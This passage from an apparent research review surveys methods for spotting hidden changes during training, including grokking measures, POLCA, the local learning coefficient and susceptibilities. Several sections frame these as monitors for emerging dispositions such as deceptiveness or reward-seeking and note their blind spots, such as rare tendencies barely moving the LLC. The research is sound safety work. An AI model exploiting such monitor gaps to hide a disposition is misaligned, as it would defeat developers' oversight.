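where L₀ is BERT's usual loss and the attention term is a sum over linked pairs. With a positive λ, training penalises this attention, and with a negative λ, it rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

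| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems a little too strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing (a BLiMP accuracy of 0.5). They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may do other harm too, because a word's grammatical neighbours help with many non-grammatical predictions. Still, the suppressed model showed no clear onset of either the structure or the ability, which supports a causal link between the two. Encouraging the structure did not improve grammar, so a higher structure score does not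 always mean better grammar.

The effect of the suppression depended on its timing. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to reduce their loss with a different strategy. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before then, the syntactic structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better for a while, though the advantage faded with longer training. After prolonged suppression, the sharp rise in the attachment score never occurred. Models performed worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the other strategy was forming. A developer who reacts to an alarm by immediately changing the training could therefore do more damage than one who goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

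### Measures designed in hindsight

The two measures for modular addition could not have given warning during the run, because they depend on the network's five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by reverse-engineering the finished network. Those frequencies would not have helped on a run with a different seed, because each seed produces its own set. One of the other networks used k = 2, 9, 19 and 31.

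They do offer a way to handle later runs. Addition modulo 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, so a researcher can compute excluded loss for each one and follow the largest value. This gives broadly similar curves and requires knowing only the general form of the algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the two measures to the wider problem of composing elements in mathematical groups, and again finds memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, with some overlap between them. Researchers can therefore use what they learn from one trained network to follow how the next one develops, provided that it solves a similar problem in a similar way.

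Even then, we could not use the measures to predict when the jump will come, since Nanda and colleagues say they have no general threshold for doing so.

Chen and colleagues were in a better position because earlier researchers had already described syntactic attention in finished BERT models, so anyone could have tracked the attachment score from the first step of a new run. But they can identify an onset only in hindsight, because they define it as the point where a curve's slope increases most over the whole run. Locating that point requires measurements from after it, and a sharper bend later in the run would replace it.

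### Splitting the loss to find hidden changes

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden changes without deciding beforehand what the model should be learning. The average loss can hide such changes. In Nanda and colleagues' run on five-digit addition, the loss on each output digit dropped suddenly, but one of the drops was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another.

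Kangaslahti and colleagues divide the loss by example and also by direction in parameter space, since a single example may depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, and collect them into one set.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the parameters moved along it. A further term corrects for curvature.
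3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example and direction, then group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 345 + 271, the tens add up to 11, so the model has to carry a 1 into the hundreds. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not carrying, and at most 51% of the items in any group involved a carry. In the best POLCA group, 97% did. Comparing best groups favours a method that makes more groups, but POLCA's second direction alone produced a group in which 90% of the items involved a carry. About 36% of the POLCA groups changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups from the ordinary loss did.

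In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Because Kangaslahti and colleagues had not chosen a concept in advance, they had to look at the examples in each group to find out what it was about.

POLCA does not yet work as a live monitor. It builds its set of directions from checkpoints throughout training and groups complete curves, so as published it needs a finished run. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that the curvature calculation takes a lot of compute, that the method needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and that one direction may mix several concepts. Using it to study dispositions adds another problem, because POLCA can only group the examples it has, and those may not include any that separate honesty from pleasing a grader.

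### Signals that need no known circuit

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) treat a network as an encoder, which turns each input into a list of activations, and a readout, the final layer, which turns the activations into an answer. For one of their measures, the critical dimension, they group the activations by correct answer and project them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries still separate the groups at least half the time. A representation with a lower critical dimension is more likely to generalise.

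Researchers need the correct answers to compute this measure, but they don't need to know how the network finds them. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, Chou and colleagues found that the representation improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the readout fitted the training examples faster. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account of slow progress while test performance stays flat. The measure would be harder to apply to a disposition, because researchers often have no correct answers to group examples by.

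Other proposals use cheaper signals:

- *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switches off neurons at random and measures how much test accuracy varies as a result. In modular addition, this variance rises before grokking.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) marks the onset of change when a geometric quantity exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor. The rule comes from earlier work, so its thresholds were not chosen to suit the new tasks.
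- *ILDR* (2026) favours measuring how cleanly the activations separate different classes. It argues that the overall size of the weights usually shifts only at or after the jump. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, however, the weights began to shrink during circuit formation.

The local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, needs no known circuit either.

### Forecasts with the rules fixed in advance

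A signal that rises before every jump in capability may also rise in runs where no jump comes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, therefore scores warnings by lead time and false alarms. Across 466 grokking runs, some signals did well until the test became harder. One signal that used no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test Howe had specified in advance. It raised false alarms and mostly detected changes Howe had made to the training method.

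A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning on networks that classify handwritten digits. It too gave no advance warning when the training method changed. The result also warrants caution because Chou and colleagues judged an earlier example of grokking on the same kind of task to be spurious. In their analysis, an unusual training setup first made the representation worse, which only looked like delayed generalisation.

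Howe had more success with a precursor that researchers already understood, the previous-token head that induction heads depend on. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, this head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps before the model could copy repeated text. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then froze the threshold and the forecast interval and tested them on new runs. Copying began within the interval in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the threshold crossing and copying, so Howe replaced the fixed delay in the forecast with a proportional one, which was right in all five runs of another blind test.

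These results partly answer the hindsight objection, because the alarm and its threshold existed before the runs they were tested on. But the results still depended on a detailed account of the capability, drawn from earlier models.

Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful by itself. In all 10 runs where induction could not form, the precursor still appeared and set off a false alarm. When the alarm also required a small rise in copying, there were no false alarms and the median lead was 1,900 steps, so the more reliable warning was partly a behavioural test. An alarm for deception could fail in the same way if it relied on a component that honest models also use.

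## Learning stages found with the local learning coefficient

Howe's best alarm depended on knowing beforehand that induction heads need a previous-token head. Nobody knows the corresponding parts for deceptiveness or reward-seeking. Researchers can compute the local learning coefficient (LLC) without that knowledge, from a checkpoint, the loss function and a sample of training data. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a solution, and researchers use it as a measure of the solution's effective complexity. If a new structure makes the model more complex, the LLC should rise even if nobody was looking for it.

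### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Suppose training has reached a setting of the parameters, w*, where the loss is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. This volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC describes how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

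for small ε, where c is a constant. (For some minima, the formula also contains a power of log ε.) Three small examples show how this works. In each, the lowest loss is 0.

- **Loss w².** The loss is below ε when w lies within ε^(1/2) of zero. The length of that interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- **Loss w⁴.** The loss is below ε when w lies within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4.
- **Loss (u + v)².** The low-loss settings form a strip around the line u = −v. Within a bounded region, the area of the strip is proportional to its width, and so to ε^(1/2). Again λ = 1/2.

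The last model has two parameters, but only their sum affects the loss, so its λ is the same as for a single parameter. With the loss u² + v², where both parameters matter separately, λ is 1. If d parameters all matter in this quadratic way, λ is d/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters in effective use, though a parameter in use can contribute less than a half. For example, at ε = 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero when the loss is w², but only within 0.1 when it is w⁴. The w⁴ loss requires less precision and has a lower λ.

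Lau and colleagues also express this as information. Halving an already small tolerance ε takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

A solution is degenerate if some changes to the parameters near it have little or no effect on the loss. More degenerate solutions have a lower LLC. The LLC differs from the sharpness of a minimum, because the loss 100w² curves much more steeply than w² but has the same LLC. Measures based on second derivatives at w = 0 cannot distinguish the loss w⁴ from one that doesn't depend on w.

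### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the parameters at random and measure how much the loss rises. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the disturbed settings − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training samples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low losses. The theory gives β = 1/log n. The disturbed settings come from a probability distribution proportional to

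exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

so a setting is more likely if its loss L(w) is low and it is close to the checkpoint w*. The number γ, the localisation strength, determines how close the samples stay.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
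3. Pull them back towards the checkpoint, in proportion to γ and to the distance they have moved.
4. Add a random number to each parameter.
5. Record the loss and go back to the second step.

With a step size η, each round changes the parameters by

(η/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance η

The small examples show why the estimate works. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of w² equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. For (u + v)², samples can spread along the line u = −v without raising the loss, so movement along that line adds nothing to the estimate, which is again 1/2.

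Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps and whose true LLCs are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum ended with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. The LLC therefore distinguished solutions with similar training losses, which a monitor for hidden changes would also have to do.

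### Why learning might proceed in stages

Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect stages. After n samples, a Bayesian learner assigns each parameter setting w a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(−nL(w)).

Consider all the settings near one minimum, where the loss is L. Those that contribute most to the total probability have a loss within about 1/n of the minimum, and by the definition of λ their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

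F = nL + λ log n

The learner puts most of its probability where the free energy is lowest. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second in proportion to log n, so accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 60. B has an advantage of 0.02n from its lower loss and an extra penalty of 50 log n for its complexity. These are equal when n = 2,500 log n, or at about 25,350 samples using natural logarithms.

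| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,353 | A |
| 25,000 | 2,601 | 2,608 | A, by about 560 to 1 |
| 26,000 | 2,702 | 2,690 | B, by more than 100,000 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 5,108 | 4,649 | B |

Increasing the data by 4%, from 25,000 to 26,000 samples, almost completely reverses the preference. At the switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises. If a learner went through several such switches, its LLC would rise at each one and plateau in between.

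Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, so this argument is only a reason to look for stages. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) provides some evidence that the two kinds of learning are connected. It studies small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, and compares their transitions during training with those that the free energy predicts. In one set of these networks, every transition observed during training lowered the loss and raised the learning coefficient, as a Bayesian switch would.

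### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025, first released in 2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the method to two transformers. One was a language model with two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters, like the small models in which Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or dipped close enough to zero. Peaks, troughs and brief plateaus in the LLC can therefore all be boundaries. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "close enough", but once researchers have fixed these, the procedure needs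 no further judgement.

Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient to divide the language model's training into five stages, then looked for matching changes in the model's structure and behaviour.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned or formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common sequences of three or four tokens |
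| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

Some of the evidence fits the stage boundaries closely. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to matching how often one token follows another in the training data. Setting the model's position information to zero made almost no difference to its loss before that point, but increased the loss afterward. Other changes fit the boundaries less closely. For example, the previous-token heads strengthened during both of the stages between steps 6,500 and 17,000.

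These boundaries are hard to see in the loss, which fell at an almost steady rate per doubling of the training steps. From the figures in the table, that rate was about 0.43 between steps 900 and 6,500, 0.46 from then until step 8,500, and 0.40 from then until step 17,000. Over the same three periods, the LLC rose, fell and rose again.

The drop in the LLC at step 6,500 also came about 2,000 steps before the induction heads began to form, which agrees with Howe's finding that previous-token heads are an early sign of copying. But a developer could not have predicted copying from the LLC alone. Locating the boundary also requires later checkpoints, as does locating the onset of Chen and colleagues' attachment score.

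Hoogland and colleagues found an even earlier sign with a more specific measurement. Before step 6,500, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit had begun to write to and read from the same directions in the model's activations. This began before any measurable change in the circuit's attention patterns or the model's outputs. The researchers knew which pairs of heads to examine because they had the finished model.

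All five training runs, each with a different random seed, went through the first four stages. In three of them, the LLC curve split the last stage in two. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from this split because their estimates are noisy late in training.

### A simplification that changed behaviour on unusual inputs

The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each sequence contained several examples, and each example paired a list of four input numbers with an output. The output was a weighted sum of the four numbers plus noise. The weights were different in every sequence, so the model had to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next output.

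| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict zero for every input |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to infer the weights from examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights collapsed near the output, worse on very large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spread to earlier parts of the network |
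| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

A model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the weights average to zero across sequences. The model then learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose steeply. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell by about a third of what it had gained, while the loss fell by only 0.12.

The network seems to have become simpler during this time. Its layer-normalisation modules rescale the activations and multiply each component by a trained weight. Many of these weights went to zero in the module just before the output. When such a weight is zero, changes to the later parameters that act on that component may no longer affect the answer. Each parameter that goes from ordinary use to having no effect lowers λ by 1/2, so taken literally, a fall of 44 would correspond to about 88 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues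 conjecture only that the collapse of the weights to zero explains part of the fall, and they say that the precise relation is unclear. They used no weight decay or other explicit penalty that would have pushed the weights towards zero.

The embedding, which turns each input into activations, had started to collapse earlier, in the second half of the stage that ended at step 40,000, when the LLC was still rising, though more slowly. The embedding had five directions available, four for the numbers in x and one for y. The weakest came to account for only 2.9% of the variation in the activations just after the embedding, while each of the others accounted for about 24%. The LLC combines changes across the whole network, so a growing structure can hide a shrinking one, much as the average loss can hide a change on a few tokens.

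The model's behaviour did change, but ordinary tests would have missed it. The model became worse at using the examples when inputs were much larger than those it usually saw in training, while it kept improving on typical sequences. It also kept improving on sequences whose hidden weights were unusually large, so the damage was specific to large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues date a clear deterioration to between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, well after the LLC began to fall at step 40,000.

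Of the study's results, this one comes closest to the problem of dispositions. A test on familiar inputs would have shown the model improving slightly, even as its behaviour on other inputs was getting worse. But the change was a loss of competence, and nobody showed that the collapsing weights caused it. The warning is also less impressive than the dates suggest, because the loss curve clearly shows the boundary at step 40,000 too. The LLC also shows that the model was becoming simpler from then on.

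The boundaries missed other changes in behaviour. Within a single stage, the model's predictions shrank for inputs of unusual size between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and had recovered for moderately unusual ones by step 23,000. Five runs with different seeds gave the same five stages with very little variation, so the LLC seems to detect large changes reliably but miss some of the smaller ones.

### Gradient descent does not choose as a Bayesian learner would

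The free-energy argument compares solutions regardless of where they are in parameter space, but gradient descent has to move from one solution to the other and may never reach it. The Alignment Forum post *degeneracies are sticky for sgd* demonstrates this with losses that depend on one or two parameters.

One example has two minima with the same loss. Near the first, the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, and near the second, as the sixth power. Their local learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. With enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on the second because it is simpler. In the simulations, gradient descent that started near the first minimum stayed there.

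Another example had no barrier. The lowest loss lay along a line, and the Bayesian probability was concentrated around one point on it. Gradient descent moved towards this point if the loss rose with the square of the distance from the line. If the loss rose with the fourth power, gradient descent stopped wherever it reached the line, because its randomness comes from differences between batches of data, and those differences disappear on the line.

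Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian account as an analogy that guided their method, and write that the general connection to neural network training "remains to be understood". They base their case on the match between the stages and other measurements. This is reasonable because the LLC describes the loss around a checkpoint regardless of how training reached it.

Their own results, though, are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian switch. In three of the ten stages, the loss and the LLC both fell, so the later solution has a lower free energy than the earlier one for every number of samples, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. A Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start, but these models reached it only after thousands of steps. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their example of a switch covers only rises in the LLC, and that current theories of neural network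 development don't account for the falls. The free energy argument therefore explains why a rise might be sudden, but it explains much less about the simplification that accompanied worse behaviour on large inputs.

### The estimates depend on the sampler

The numerical value of an LLC estimate has little meaning without the sampler settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that, for one trained model, the estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of γ, the localisation strength. The paper concludes that researchers must hold the settings constant when comparing estimates, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are complicated.

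Hoogland and colleagues did use the same settings throughout each run. They searched over combinations of settings and checked the sampler's progress for three kinds of failure:

- The steps can be so large that the estimates diverge.
- The steps can be so small that the estimates have not settled by the time sampling stops.
- With too little localisation, the parameters can escape to a better solution elsewhere.

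Settings that work at the end of training can still fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked some earlier checkpoints. They used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. In the regression model, repeated estimates with different noise had a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. The fall of 44.1 is much larger than that, but the final rise of 3.56 is smaller.

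The error in LLC estimates may change during training, even with constant sampler settings. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares several samplers on deep linear networks, where the true values are known. SGLD performed well at typical points, but at more degenerate points its estimates were too low and varied more. If the same is true of transformers, SGLD would exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network becomes more degenerate. Variants that adapt the step size for each parameter gave estimates that were too high at typical points. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* chose among samplers and settings by how well they reproduced the known values for deep linear networks. This helps with calibration, but the true values for language models are unknown.

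The localisation also changes what the estimate measures. In theory, a parameter with the loss cw² adds 1/2 to the LLC however small c is, provided it isn't zero. With localisation, the estimator's average works out instead as

nβc / (2nβc + γ)

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size, 100, in the theoretical value of nβ, which gives nβ = 100/log 100, or about 22. With γ = 100, a parameter with c = 100 adds 0.49 to the estimate, but one with c = 0.1 adds only 0.02. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a parameter that strongly affects only one token in a thousand would add little to the estimate, like the parameter with c = 0.1.

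A disposition that appears only in rare situations could strongly affect behavior in those situations yet hardly change the estimated LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only certain large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce stages of their own.

Compute is a smaller problem at this scale. The estimates for the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The additional runs used fewer sampling chains and took about 2 hours each on Google's TPU processors. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so it would be substantial for a model thousands of times larger.

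### Checkpoints are not exact minima

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training, when the loss is still falling. A sampler that starts at such a checkpoint might move toward lower loss. The average loss over its samples would then be lower than the loss at the checkpoint, and the estimate could be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

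Hoogland and colleagues agree that the method's success away from a minimum is surprising. They got stable estimates throughout training as long as the localisation was strong enough. Lau and colleagues had also recovered correct values from parameters found by training, which may not have been exact minima. Possibly the estimate gives the LLC of a different loss function, one for which the checkpoint is at a critical point. Nobody has worked out what that function would be, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question open.

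For now, it seems safest to interpret a mid-training estimate as a measure of how sensitive the loss is to small disturbances near the checkpoint. The estimate can still reveal changes, but it is uncertain whether a higher value means greater complexity in the exact sense of the definition. Strong localisation makes the estimates more stable, but it also reduces the contribution of parameters that only weakly affect the average loss.

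### From a boundary to an explanation

A change in the LLC does not show what has formed. Hoogland and colleagues could interpret most of their stages because Olsson and colleagues and others had already described the structures that a small attention-only model develops, and because they had suitable tests for previous-token heads and induction heads. Even so, they found no significant change in the last stage of either model. They also don't know why the language model's LLC fell while its previous-token heads were forming, though they suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

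The match between stages and structures is also less decisive than it looks in a table. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall into at least one of them. A change that begins or ends at a stage boundary, as the use of position did at step 900, is stronger evidence. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour, and describe their evidence as suggestive. They did not test whether the changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure, or the other way round.

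They present the LLC as an alternative to measures like those Nanda and colleagues derived for modular addition, and accept that researchers still have to interpret any change it detects. A developer could use it to choose which checkpoints to examine closely, but a rise in the LLC would by itself be a poor reason to stop a run.

A disposition might not show up in the LLC at all, because the LLC depends on the data that researchers use to compute the loss. Suppose that training gradually moved an agent in Brown and Young's mazes from liking red to liking crosses, while the only object in every maze was a red cross. The LLC on those mazes would change only if the two solutions differed in complexity, meaning how tightly the mazes constrain the parameters.

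Researchers could compute the loss on mazes where colour and shape conflict, or on conversations where honesty conflicts with flattery. But they would then be choosing data for a disposition they already had in mind, which loses much of the LLC's advantage over a probe. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work that measures the LLC on different data and for separate parts of a network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the estimator to agents that learn from reward, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return.

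## Locating the change inside the network

The LLC of a whole network can show when a change happened, but not which part of the network changed. Later work narrows the measurement to one component or one kind of text.

### The LLC of one component

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the LLC in two ways. For the weight-refined LLC, they perturb only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and hold the rest of the network fixed. For the data-refined LLC, they compute the loss on text of their choice, such as computer code, even if the model was trained on broader data. They can combine the two to measure, for example, how tightly the loss on code constrains one head. Both restrictions require only small changes to the sampler.

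The refined LLCs of separate components do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, the loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2 for the two parameters together. If either parameter is fixed, the loss is quadratic in the other and again has an LLC of 1/2. The two refined values therefore sum to 1, twice the LLC of the whole. A refined LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains a component when the other parameters are held fixed, not the component's share of a total.

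The requirement of a local minimum is even harder to meet here, because a model trained on mixed text need not be at a minimum of the loss on code. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the values are accurate for a transformer, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

### How attention heads came to differ

They applied these measures to the same two-layer, attention-only model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The model has eight attention heads in each layer. They sorted the heads into previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram heads, based on the behaviour of the finished model. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, typically three or four, which may have gaps between them.

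Early in training, the weight-refined LLC followed a similar curve for every head. The curves then diverged, and clustering them by shape produced groups that matched the types of head. In the second layer, the final values were higher for heads that had memorised more multigrams and lower for heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction. This fits with interpreting the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a component.

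Changing the data gave a sharper test, because the researchers could predict the results beforehand. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have higher values on code than on the training text, and heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code to have lower ones. Both predictions held. The model's two induction heads had nearly identical values on the training text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablations confirmed that the two heads do different things, as removing the one with the higher value did the most damage to repeated patterns that contain punctuation and special characters.

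Wang and colleagues also used the data-refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described. Simple multigrams need only one layer of attention, so they used text generated by a one-layer transformer to measure how much each head of the two-layer model specialised in them. From around steps 6,500 to 8,500, the heads' LLC values on this text fell relative to those on ordinary text. Among the multigram heads, the decline was much larger in the first layer than in the second. They hypothesised that the first-layer heads were shifting from handling simple multigrams themselves to supplying information to the second layer.

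Wang and colleagues tested this hypothesis on closing brackets, which one second-layer head specialises in. To see whether that head relied on the first-layer multigram heads, they removed those heads' contribution to its input and left the rest of the network unchanged. For nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, the removal began to raise the loss at about the time the hypothesis predicted. For simple parentheses, it made little difference by the end of training. Over the same period, the second-layer multigram heads increasingly read from the directions that the first-layer ones write to.

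In this case, the internal measurement showed where to look, and the interventions established what was there. But the location was identified in hindsight, because the clustering compares whole curves and the types of head come from the finished model.

### Measuring the response to a single token

Susceptibilities, a related measure, show how a component bears on each individual token. As for the LLC, researchers disturb a component's weights at random around a checkpoint. They record how much each disturbance raises the average loss, and how much the loss on one particular token changes compared with that average. The susceptibility of the component for that token is

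χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose that four disturbances of a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "Dursley" after "Mrs" by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The token's loss rises by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 more than the average, which gives a susceptibility of −0.025. A negative value means that damage to the head hurts this prediction more than most, so the head supports it. A positive value means that damage to the head makes this token relatively more likely, so the head works against it. The susceptibility is zero if the token's loss rises exactly as much as the average.

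A component's susceptibility to a token in a given context is approximately proportional to the rate at which the component's refined LLC would change if that token became slightly more common in that context. A researcher can therefore use one set of disturbances to estimate the effects of many small changes in the data, without choosing a new dataset for each.

### A map of tokens during training

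In the two-layer model, every token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) treated these as the coordinates of a point and plotted many tokens on a flat map using UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together. They compared maps from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and coloured each token by type, such as the start of a word, a number, a space or part of a repeated sequence.

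A single direction, in which all heads support a token or all heads oppose it, accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. The specialisation of heads shows up in the remainder.

Induction was visible on the map. Repeated sequences were mixed in with everything else across its width at step 9,000 but had separated by step 17,500. The averages show the timing in more detail. The susceptibilities for repeated sequences stayed small until about step 2,000, then changed slowly, and began changing quickly at some point before step 10,000. The heads' prefix-matching scores changed mostly later, between steps 8,500 and 17,500. But a measure of how strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads had also begun to rise at around step 2,000, so the susceptibilities did not reveal the change earlier than the best existing internal measure. Their advantage is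 that a researcher needs to know only what a repeated sequence looks like, not which heads will process it.

The researchers also found a structure in the maps that they had not been looking for. From about step 1,000, the susceptibilities for spaces, line breaks and similar tokens began to shift, and by step 9,000 the ones that follow other spacing tokens had formed a separate cluster. In the final map these tokens form a fin that sticks out from the main body, and those further out along it tend to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The model seems to have learned to tell spaces apart by counting the ones before them, though Wang and colleagues cannot fully explain how. Models trained from three other random seeds developed similar maps.

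A developer would want this kind of discovery from a monitor, since nobody had to name the structure in advance. But the conditions were favourable because spaces are very common in this model's tokens, partly due to how its tokeniser splits text. A person also still had to look at the map and ask what the fin was. As with the LLC, a tendency that appears only rarely would hardly show. *Embryology of a Language Model* gives the model's size, 3 million parameters, as the study's main limitation.

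### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether such measurements point to the right components in a larger model, using all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

The task was to predict the next token in strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), at positions where that token is a closing bracket. The right answer depends on the most recent bracket still open. Pythia-1B learned this gradually and only partly. The finished model gave the correct closing bracket the highest probability at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the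 time.

Ji and colleagues first worked out how the model does this, using interventions and other standard interpretability tools but no measurements of geometry. They found 26 components that work in five stages:

1. The eight heads and the MLP of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads update a record of the brackets that are still open.
3. Five later heads read off which type of bracket has to be closed.
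4. One MLP turns that type into the matching closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

To check this account, they found the directions in the activations that encode the open brackets and removed them from the outputs of the second-stage components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit could therefore serve as an independent standard for the geometric measurements.

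### Average curvature and causal effect

The main geometric measurement was the Fisher trace. When researchers disturb a component slightly, the model's predictions move away from the original ones. Ji and colleagues measure the distance between them with the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. Near the checkpoint, this distance rises like a parabola in every direction, and some parabolas are steeper than others. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the curvatures in the different directions, and each parameter moves at random with standard deviation r, then the average distance is

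r² × ½(μ₁ + μ₂ + …)

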